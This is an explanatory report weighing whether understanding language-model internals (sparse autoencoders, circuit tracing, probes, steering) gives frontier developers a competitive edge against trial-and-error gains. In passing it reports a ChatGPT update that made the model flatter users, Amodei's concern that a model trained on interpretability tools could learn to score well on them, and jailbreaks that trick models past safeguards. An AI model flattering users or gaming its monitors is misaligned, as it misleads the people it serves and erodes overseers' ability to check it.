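# Whether understanding model internals gives frontier AI developers a competitive edge

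## What counts as understanding, and what counts as an edge

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model produces its outputs, by examining what happens inside it. This report concerns the general-purpose language models behind products such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the highest level of capability. For most of its short history, interpretability was a scientific pursuit and a branch of safety research. There is now a commercial argument for it too. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would try to turn interpretability into a unique advantage over competitors. Sceptics reply that developers built today's frontier models with very little knowledge of their mechanisms. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of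 it arises because people mean different things by "understanding" and "advantage", so both words need defining first.

### Why a trained model is opaque

A food delivery app lets its users tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. Nobody writes the equivalent lines for a language model. Engineers choose an architecture (the layout of the calculation), a body of text, and a rule for learning from it. The model starts as a very long list of random numbers, its weights. Training feeds it text, measures how badly it predicted what came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. In symbols, one step is

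θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

where θ is the list of weights, L the loss (the measure of error), ∇L the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η the size of the step. The rule fits on one line. Repeating it an enormous number of times leaves billions of numbers that no person picked. Amodei borrows a phrase for this from Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder: such systems are "grown more than they are built". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, put the heading "Intellect we don't fully understand" over the opening of his own essay.

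"Opaque" can mislead, though, because nothing in the model is hidden from its developer. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an experimenter can record every weight and every intermediate value at every step of training. The developer already has all the data it needs to understand its model, but the model is so complex that the developer lacks a way to interpret them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares the situation to evolution, which produces complex organisms from simple principles.

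### One question, followed through the tools

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues analyzed how the model produces this answer, and this section uses their analysis to introduce most of the field's vocabulary.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. These numbers then pass through a stack of layers of two types. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, such as from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information at each position. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. It computes new activations for each question using the same weights.

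Researchers learn very little from reading activations one by one, because most neurons, the units that produce them, respond to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to concepts people can recognise. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that these patterns usually involve many neurons firing together. In the standard picture, a feature is a direction in the space of possible activations, and a concept such as "Texas" is present to the extent that the activations point in its direction.

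How does anyone find the direction for Texas? The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to split activations into many features, few of them active at once. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, built three of them for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Each one takes the activations x and tries to rebuild them as a weighted sum of feature directions:

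x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active (zero or more), and b is a constant. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises a bad copy, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Nobody tells the network which concepts to look for, so people or another AI model label each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it. The largest of the three networks had about 34 million features, and each of the three used fewer than 300 on an average token.

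*Scaling Monosemanticity* also includes a question similar to the Dallas one, asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The researchers switched off active features one at a time and measured how much each mattered to the answer, "Sacramento". The five that mattered most represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When they asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Lakers feature still mattered but the California feature hardly did. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the capital question, so a list of the most active features would have been a poor guide to which ones affected the answer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* calls the example somewhat cherry-picked.

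A list of features doesn't show how they work together. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a step of the model's computation. Finding circuits is the main goal of mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a model into parts and the steps they carry out. For the Dallas question, the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a tool related to the sparse autoencoder that *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. A sparse autoencoder redescribes the activations at one point in the model, while the transcoder learns to reproduce what the MLP layers do to them, which lets researchers calculate how much each feature adds to the features after it. In the resulting diagram, the Dallas features activate Texas features, and Texas together with "capital" activates features that push the model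 towards saying "Austin". The diagram also shows a shortcut to the answer alongside these two steps.

That diagram describes the transcoder, a stand-in that could be wrong about Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. Then they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a matching question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that a Texas step sits between the question and the answer. But Dallas is one of the method's successes, and the team got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

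The California swap is also an example of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. Steering does not require identifying a circuit. Anthropic made "Golden Gate Claude" by turning up a single feature, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, so far that the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Templeton and colleagues set a feature for unsafe code to five times its highest observed value, and the model wrote a short C program with a buffer overflow, which it did not do without the change.

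Probes are simpler still. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as harmful intent, from a model's activations, or a regression if the property is a quantity. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran tens of thousands of place names, such as "Dallas", through Llama 2 models, whose weights Meta had published, and fitted a linear formula from the activations to latitude and longitude. On places left out of the fitting, the formula for the largest model explained 91% of the variation in location worldwide, 86% within the United States, and 36% within New York City.

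*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined these scores and found that the spelling of the names alone accounts for half to two-thirds of the raw score for world and US places. The probes still captured most of what spelling left unexplained, so the model's internals do contain information about location. But as Gurnee and Tegmark warn, the presence of information does not imply that the model uses it. The Texas swap gives evidence of use, but it took far more equipment to get. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) cites a large body of evidence that models represent many concepts as straight-line directions. Probes and steering both rely on this regularity, since such directions are easy to read and manipulate.

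The alternative to studying a model's internals is to use black-box methods, which rely only on its inputs, outputs and written reasoning. For example, a developer can ask Haiku which state Dallas is in, vary the question a hundred ways and count the errors. This cannot establish whether a Texas step took part in the original answer, but a developer with a product to ship may not care. Any commercial case for studying internals has to show an advantage over black-box methods, which are often cheaper.

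### Three kinds of knowledge

People in this debate use "understanding" for at least three bodies of knowledge, and they came about in different ways.

One kind of understanding is knowledge of the regularities of training, the most famous of which are the scaling laws. As Simon and colleagues summarise them, within one family of architectures, a model's final loss follows a power law in the computation spent, the amount of data and the size of the network. For computation C, the simplest form is L ≈ a·C^(−α), so every tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^(−α). A developer can train small models, fit the curve, and forecast the loss of a large one before paying to train it. Nobody yet knows why the curve has this shape or what determines the exponent α, and the curve doesn't describe anything inside the model, such as a representation of Texas.

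Another kind of understanding is knowing what an architecture's components do. For example, attention moves information between positions in any transformer, the architecture behind these models, regardless of its training. Engineers know some of this because they designed the parts for a purpose. Researchers discovered some of it by studying models. Amodei recounts that Anthropic's early work on language models found mechanisms for copying and for matching sequential patterns. But Ameisen and colleagues note that large components play many unrelated roles across different texts, which is why their team looked for finer-grained units.

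The last is knowledge of the mechanisms in one particular model, such as how Claude 3.5 Haiku goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. This knowledge is about one set of weights and may not carry over to another. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that separate analyses of three models (Haiku, a second closed model, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B) found very similar two-step circuits for this question, so at least one mechanism recurs in models from different developers. But one question about state capitals is a small sample, and researchers chose it partly because it is so easy to follow.

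Simon and colleagues liken the study of training, which is quantitative but doesn't address meaning, to physics. They liken mechanistic interpretability, which does address meaning but is still mostly qualitative, to biology. Researchers in the two fields do use each other's methods. Anthropic used scaling laws, which predict the performance of larger models from smaller ones, to tune its sparse autoencoders at a smaller scale before the expensive runs on Sonnet.

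The leaders' commercial claims concern mechanisms in particular models. Amodei writes about an "MRI for AI" and about explaining decisions. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, he described mechanistic interpretability as looking inside models to understand "exactly why they do what they do", and said it had no commercial value for the first four years or so that Anthropic worked on it. Counting scaling laws as "understanding" would make the claim of a competitive edge trivially true, because nobody disputes that they already guide how developers spend their computing budgets. Sceptics can point out that developers still train neural networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and so can manage without knowledge of mechanisms, but such knowledge could still be valuable to a company that had it.

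The rest of this report counts a gain only if it comes from examining what happens inside a trained model, so scaling laws don't count. Knowledge of components counts if it came from such an examination, but not if it came from a design choice that happened to work. Probes and steering count even when nobody can describe the mechanism behind the direction they use. The understanding they provide is shallow, and whether it is enough to make money is one of the points in dispute.

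### Four routes to an edge

A competitive edge means higher revenue, lower costs or earlier releases than rivals, and it lasts until they can copy its source. Interpretability could create an edge in four ways, each with its own test.

1. A better model. Someone looks inside, changes the training or the design because of what they saw, and gets a more capable model than trial and error would have given them for the same effort. Getting the same capability from less training computation, which is a form of algorithmic progress, belongs here as well.
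2. A cheaper model to run or repair. Running costs include the computation behind each answer and the monitoring around it. Repair means finding a fault and removing it without breaking something else. The saving has to show up against the best black-box method for the same job.
3. A customer who pays more. Contracts, prices and market share count as evidence. A buyer who tells a survey that explanations are important has not yet paid for one.
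4. Permission to sell sooner. A regulator, or a developer's own release rules, lets a model out earlier, or into a market closed to others, because of evidence from inside it.

All four count as an edge only if rivals can't quickly copy them. If a rival can read the paper and have the same thing running by the next quarter, the whole industry gets better or cheaper models and no one company gets ahead. That would be good for customers but would give a board little reason to fund the work. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published in September 2026, every frontier developer now has a team whose job is to work out what its own AI is doing, so merely having such a team sets no company apart.

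Methods also spread more easily than findings. Ameisen and colleagues published guidance and code so that others could repeat their work, and anyone with a model's weights can now trace circuits in it. A rival cannot look up where the Texas features are in Haiku, and would have little use for their location because its own model has different weights. For the same reason, Haiku's owner may have to search again when its next model arrives. There is no fixed number of months that an edge must last, but it must last long enough to earn back more than the research cost.

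## The case that understanding will pay

### Amodei's claim

In April 2025, Amodei urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to put more resources into interpretability. He added that, "if it helps", Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions. He said competitors who didn't want this should invest more in interpretability too.

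Amodei had sounded more cautious at the Council on Foreign Relations early that year. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that the work had no commercial value for about four years and that its value was "a little bit in the distance". He was answering a question about whether Anthropic's talk of its mission was just marketing. As evidence that it wasn't, he said the company had paid for an interpretability team through fierce competition and published all of its work, because understanding models is "a public good that benefits everyone". Economists define a public good as something nobody can be kept from using, so it is hard to see how one could give a company a unique advantage. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic publishes its methods but keeps private what it finds in its own models.

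The April sentence is both a forecast and an attempt to recruit rivals, and these aims conflict because the advantage stops being unique if OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the advice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the tactic behind such appeals a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and uses "market-like forces" to draw other companies into it. When a new hire says that some practice made them choose Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become much more interested in it. A warning about a coming commercial advantage would work the same way, since rivals only have to believe that interpretability might be profitable. The sentence is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expected much revenue from interpretability. The four years of funding are no stronger as evidence,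 since by Amodei's account the company had other reasons for funding the work.

He later spoke more broadly to Fortune's Jeremy Kahn about "synergies" between safety work and models that appeal to businesses, which "value trust and reliability". Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, adds that businesses also care about interpretability, but reports that Claude was winning them over largely by performing better at their tasks, especially coding. Kahn attributes Claude's security to a written constitution used in training, filtered training data, classifiers that screen prompts and answers, and staff who attack the model to find its weaknesses. As he describes them, none of these requires looking at activations.

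Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, aims to make safety in general something on which AI companies compete. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, notes that interpretability is one of four areas he thinks would benefit from slower progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards safety problems it can help with now or within 18 months. That shift could still produce something to sell, but Lindsey's stated motives include monitoring models and investigating their misbehaviour.

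### From opacity to new markets

Amodei's 2025 essay contains an argument for the commercial claim, although he presents most of it as an argument about risk. He says developers cannot fully set limits on what an opaque model will do, so businesses don't use such models in finance or safety-critical work, where a small number of mistakes could be very harmful. By this argument, a developer that understood its model's mechanisms could narrow the range of possible errors, which would open these markets. In a few cases, such as mortgage assessments, he says the law prevents the use of opaque models because it requires an explanation for each decision.

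Running more tests is not a full substitute for understanding the model. Suppose a bank tries a model on n realistic cases and sees no serious error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A million decisions could still include about 300 serious errors. The calculation also assumes that real cases resemble the test cases, which is a bad assumption when some customers are trying to fool the model. Amodei gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Developers currently discover jailbreaks only by trying them, but someone who could see the mechanism might block them all systematically.

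Understanding model internals will bring in buyers only if opacity is what keeps them away, rather than accuracy, price or legal liability. A comparison Amodei made at the CFR event raises a doubt about this. He said that nobody can guarantee that a given person is incapable of some bad behaviour, and that the same is true of models but not of code, which engineers can formally verify. Yet banks and hospitals employ people in these high-stakes jobs, and manage the risk with training, supervision and insurance, without examining anyone's brain. There are good replies to this, for instance that a court can hold an employee responsible, or that one flaw in a model can recur in a million conversations at once. But a buyer might be able to deal with both responsibility and scale without seeing inside the model.

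The tools must also deliver real limits on error, which is difficult. Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the roughly 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be about 3% of the total at most. Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect *most* model problems by 2027. That would help an engineer looking for faults much more than a buyer who needs to know the worst that can happen. In 2025, Amodei bet that the full "MRI for AI" would take five to ten years. The AI safety researcher Sayash Kapoor goes further in VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, calling interpretability "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour and treating it as one tool among many.

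Amodei's argument also conflates two products, a limit on errors across everything a model might do in future and an explanation of one decision it has already made. A lender that must explain every refusal needs a method that works on every applicant, but circuit tracing succeeded on only about a quarter of prompts. Explanation is probably closer to being a product than a limit on errors, but it is also the one that black-box methods can imitate, since any chatbot will produce a fluent account of its reasons, true or not. A developer selling accurate explanations would have to find customers who can tell the difference and care about it.

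### Designing where developers now search

The other argument for a competitive edge is that a developer who knows how a model works can deliberately build a better one. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) sets out this argument. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, wrote the post after long conversations with Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, and warns that it is his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. On this account, machine learning researchers try many techniques on a benchmark and keep whatever works. With much better interpretability tools, they could find out why a model works and use that knowledge to improve it. Olah compared current practice to building bridges by piling up wood. People who have only seen bridges built that way may not realise what there is to worry about in a bigger one.

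Olah also identified automated search as the alternative that deliberate design has to outperform. In neural architecture search, for example, software tests many network designs and keeps the best, which requires no theory of why that design works better than the others.

A little arithmetic shows when looking inside would be worth the trouble. Say that an experiment costs c and improves the model with probability p, so that each improvement costs c/p on average. Inspecting the model beforehand costs an extra k and raises the probability to q. Inspection pays if

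(c + k)/q < c/p, which is the same as k < c(q/p − 1)

If inspecting a model doubles an experiment's chance of success, inspection pays as long as it costs less than the experiment. Insight is therefore worth most when experiments are expensive and blind guesses rarely work. Developers keep the cost of experiments down by trying ideas on small models and projecting the results with scaling laws. AI systems that run experiments themselves lower that cost further, though similar systems could also make inspection cheaper. The design argument needs evidence from an actual case, rather than a plausible analogy with bridges, that inspection raised the success rate enough to justify its cost.

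Interpretability tools also have to keep working as models improve. Olah noticed that stronger image classifiers contained clearer concepts than weaker ones. According to Hubinger, Olah expected this trend to continue up to roughly human-level performance, after which models would use concepts that were still clear but alien to people. If he was right, interpretability could become harder on the models that frontier developers most want to improve.

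Goodfire, a San Francisco startup that sells interpretability tools and research, has built a business on the design argument. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, describes current training in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) as an expensive process of guess-and-check, in which a developer trains the model, evaluates it, adjusts the data or the objective, and trains again. He wants to replace this with "intentional design", in which developers observe what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts to keep. He likens the change to the step from selective breeding to genetic engineering.

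His illustration is a text that solves maths problems in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training on such texts makes the model better at maths and also teaches it to talk like a pirate. Goodfire separates the two effects with a sparse autoencoder, whose features have directions dᵢ and strengths fᵢ. For each feature it calculates

aᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ fᵢ(xₜ) ⟨gₜ, dᵢ⟩

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, xₜ is the activations at token t, and gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations. The term in angle brackets measures how far the gradient lines up with the feature's direction. The size of aᵢ shows roughly how strongly the example pushes on feature i. An automatic labeller has already named the features, so a developer can ask in plain English for less pirate talk, and software can find the matching parts of the update and leave them out. Deleting those directions from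 the update doesn't work by itself, because the model finds another way to represent the same thing, but McGrath says other algorithms avoid this problem.

McGrath expects the first benefits to come in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text, when developers shape its behaviour. Much of that stage relies on a single score or a preference between two answers. A sentence of expert criticism contains far more information, and he thinks interpretability could direct it to the right parts of the model.

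McGrath concedes that the pirate example is a toy, and that a developer could get the same result by generating maths solutions without the pirate talk, or by training on pairs of good and bad answers. He claims that intentional design has an advantage over these black-box methods because it works on each example during training and needs no extra data. That would be useful for problems where nobody can foresee what the data will teach, and such problems do exist. For now, he says, the techniques shape relatively simple behaviours. Features can also change their meaning during training, which makes the tools out of date. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a page for the venture capital firm's podcast, includes a much bolder forecast from Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, that neural networks will be fully decoded by 2028.

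A common objection to all such plans is the "Bitter Lesson", the AI researcher Richard Sutton's observation that general methods using more computation keep beating methods that build in human knowledge. McGrath answers that Goodfire uses more computation on backpropagation, the general procedure that works out how to change the weights, rather than writing human rules into the network. This answer is fair but incomplete. The developer can keep or reject only what the tools can detect and name, so the labels still bring in a good deal of human vocabulary.

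Goodfire's appeal to history is less convincing. The company's website says that progress in every engineering discipline has depended on fundamental science, and that AI has now reached the point where it does too. But McGrath opens his essay by calling AI a "surprising anomaly" because the technology has advanced rapidly without the science. With an exception that large, we can't use the historical pattern to predict when, or whether, guess-and-check will stop working.

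Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* gives the example of an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Before the release, OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt "off". Goodfire suggests that good debugging tools might have traced this vague impression to its causes in time. That may be right, but OpenAI released the update despite its testers' warning, so a better diagnosis would have helped only if it had changed that decision.

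Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in promoting it. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* (2026) announced $150 million in new funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion and claimed that the company had halved one language model's hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact. Goodfire and Anthropic are also not independent of each other. Amodei thanked McGrath for comments on a draft of his 2025 essay, in which he also said that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups, and Menlo Ventures has backed both companies. Still, the funding shows that some investors expect interpretability to earn money. It is weaker evidence that interpretability will pay off for frontier developers, because Goodfire's other main line of business is extracting discoveries from scientific models.

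The market argument and the design argument also conflict. Amodei wants interpretability to serve as an independent test of whether a model is safe. In a footnote, he advises developers to be very hesitant about training production models on what the tools show, since a model could learn to score well on the tools. Even consulting them too often during one training run would gradually make the test less reliable. Intentional design uses them on every training example. McGrath suggests training with tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and keeping slower, more thorough ones for a final inspection. He admits that this is hypothetical and that the two sets of tools can differ only so much if they rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts. Until someone shows that the split works, a developer that uses interpretability to improve its model may weaken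 the safety evidence it hoped to show cautious customers.

### People who expect it to work and worry

Some people who agree that understanding would make models more capable are concerned about that effect. When Hubinger asked Olah about it in 2019, Olah said that interpretability probably does speed up progress in capabilities. Olah was willing to bet that the benefits would outweigh this, because if deliberate design beats automated search, AI will advance faster but the field will also switch to models that people understand.

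In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported interpretability research and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve models. But he worried that if the field learned enough to make a real difference to safety, it would stumble on serious capability gains first. He urged researchers to keep any insights that could lead to such gains private, and to share them only with people committed to not exploiting them.

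In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) looked for cases where interpretability research had improved capabilities. They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. They found two papers on improving models that cited Anthropic's work on induction heads, a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns, as a core motivation, and the researchers behind both papers confirmed this. They thought studies of particular networks had otherwise produced very few gains. They also described a benefit that would be harder to trace, in which a tool that shows whether a model has learned some concept lets a developer get through each round of fine-tuning faster. *Interpretability externalities case study* argues that even this thin record favours capabilities, since far more papers use interpretability to improve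 capabilities than use it for alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend.

The researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted disagreed about what the record meant. One thought safety would require understanding a language model well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. He argued that such knowledge could bring massive improvements, because today's architectures came from "not-very-educated guesswork" and are unlikely to be near the limit of what the hardware allows. Stephen Casper pointed out that most techniques for making networks more interpretable make them perform worse. Neel Nanda thought interpretability had so far done little for capabilities or safety, mainly because researchers weren't very good at it yet.

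These people had no product to sell, and several of them would have preferred interpretability to have no effect on capabilities, so their agreement with Goodfire on the central premise is more interesting than another endorsement from an investor. But it adds little evidence, because they were mostly reasoning from the same general idea, that it is easier to improve something one understands, and in 2023 they had only two papers to support it.

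Soares worried about insights that everyone could use, which, unlike those Amodei hoped for, would give no company an edge. If researchers followed Soares's advice and kept their best findings private, whoever held those findings would come much closer to the "unique advantage" that Amodei described. But one commenter on Soares's post argued that interpretability is a set of tools as much as a set of insights, and that tools get good when thousands of outsiders use them, complain and fix small things. The commenter's example was PyTorch, the open-source software that many researchers use to train neural networks. A developer that kept its tools to itself would have to do all of that work alone.

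## The case that developers win without it

Developers have made language models far more capable without knowing much about what happens inside them. Sceptics expect this to continue, and they often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning. Sutton attributes the repeated success of general methods over 70 years of AI research to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount of computation, so they build in human knowledge, which is one of the few ways to improve a system under that constraint. This helps for a while, but then someone with a simpler method and far more computation overtakes them. In chess, many researchers tried to build in what people understand about the game, but the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search.

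Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that AI still relied heavily on human ingenuity. For example, people had designed image-recognition networks to recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture.

McGrath's reply that Goodfire doesn't write human rules into its networks somewhat weakens Sutton's lesson. But Sutton's essay still suggests that if more computation will soon beat a cleverer design anyway, a developer should probably spend its next million dollars on computation.

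### How developers find an improvement

A small change to the transformer shows how little explanation developers have needed. In the original design, each MLP layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, applies a simple function f to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix U:

MLP(x) = f(xW)U

Noam Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried versions with a gate, known as gated linear units or GLUs. The layer computes another product, xV, and multiplies the two results together number by number (written ⊗) before the last step:

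GLU(x) = (f(xW) ⊗ xV)U

Models with these gates performed better. Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, offered no explanation and credited their success to "divine benevolence". One version, SwiGLU, is now a standard component of language models. Six years later, when developers had already been using such gates for years, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the reasons for their success as poorly understood, and proposed an explanation based on how they affect the course of training.

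Shazeer's approach is the usual one, and it doesn't require looking inside a model. Someone proposes a change, trains small models with and without it, and compares the results. If the change helps, the team tries it at a few larger sizes and uses scaling laws to judge whether it will still help in a full-sized model.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared many such proposals, mostly on models with 223 million weights. The ordinary transformer finished training with a loss of 1.865. GeGLU, another of Shazeer's gated versions, lowered the loss to 1.807. SELU, a function whose inventors had derived it mathematically to keep activations stable in a different kind of network, raised it to 1.967. A developer choosing between the two based on the available theory would have picked SELU, which performed worse.

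### Where the gains came from

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress, rather than bigger training runs, has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

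Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate of algorithmic progress from public data. They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability Q and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = σ(α(Q − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steep it is for that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They then related capability to the computation C that went into training:

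Q = k log C + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with extra computation, and b covers everything else that makes one training recipe better than another. Ho and colleagues separated the two by studying families of models that share a recipe but differ in size, so b is constant within each family. The average k across three generations of Meta's Llama models was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

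The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because it rests on three model families that give different results. The first two generations of Llama imply factors of 5 and 4, the third implies 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. If the central figures are right, better recipes alone would have added about 0.3 units of capability a year, a little over half of the 0.55 by which leading models were improving. That fits Kaplan's account reasonably well. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a factor of 16 to 60, but a commenter on its LessWrong copy objected that the result depends mostly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used a lot of computation inefficiently.

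These figures show how fast methods improved, but not which methods were responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how much each improvement contributed to an earlier study's estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from a small modern transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of 10 in small models.

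Most of the missing gain depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, at a range of sizes up to about 29 million weights. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If this trend continues up to the computing budgets of 2023, switching to transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352. Correcting an influential 2020 scaling law by Kaplan, Amodei and others, which had led developers to use too little data for the size of their models, contributed another factor of 3.7. Everything else they counted contributed 2.6. These factors multiply to roughly 3,400, and the first two account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. The result relies on projecting from very small models to very large ones,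 and it leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained.

Better data, which they did not test, may account for some of that remainder. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of seven published recipes and seven public collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ operations of training, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain. They warn that data quality may matter less for larger models, and that many recipe changes helped mainly by stopping large training runs from breaking down. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers evidence of this kind and suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be a misnomer.

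The term "algorithmic progress" is misleading in the debate about interpretability because it suggests that the progress came from insight. Researchers calculate it as the improvement that remains after they account for computation, much as economists measure productivity as the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. A sixfold gain per year is therefore not evidence either way about whether anyone examined a model's activations.

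The largest known gains did not come from studying model internals. The transformer's inventors wanted a network that could process all of a text in parallel. The corrected scaling law came from fitting curves to the results of many training runs, and both sides already agree that this kind of knowledge about training is useful. Data teams filter web pages with classifiers trained to predict which text will improve a model's scores. Researchers have linked a few later architecture changes to the study of internals, but the gains from those were small.

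This history covers published methods, and frontier developers keep their best ones secret. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That information could include insights from model internals, or other advances such as a better way to filter web pages.

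If most gains grow with scale, trial and error also favours developers with large computing budgets. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that these developers have gained much more from new methods than small ones have. Among the large companies, though, trial and error has not produced a long lead. Ho and colleagues found in late 2025 that the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or four to five months of progress at the rate they measured. Developers can clearly compete at the frontier without understanding their models, but a rival that understood its own would have only a short gap to close.

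### Poor returns from looking inside

The argument so far is that developers haven't needed interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that its mechanistic branch has also failed to achieve its own goals. They say that companies and research institutes have spent millions of dollars and well over a decade on interpretability, with "roughly nonexistent" returns.

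Skeptics of interpretability point to several methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced the weights in layers of the network with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but researchers found a different pattern when they tried another set of texts. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team spent months identifying the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for a single task, and the team's explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind lowered the priority of its work on sparse autoencoders after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

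Hendrycks and Hiscott think these failures have a common cause. They believe a language model is a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule, and that its behaviour arises from countless weak interactions. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, but an explanation a person can use has to fit into about a paragraph. Compressing them that much would lose the unusual cases, which are often the ones that cause harm. They add that if such a short explanation existed, engineers could probably have built a far smaller and more efficient model in the first place.

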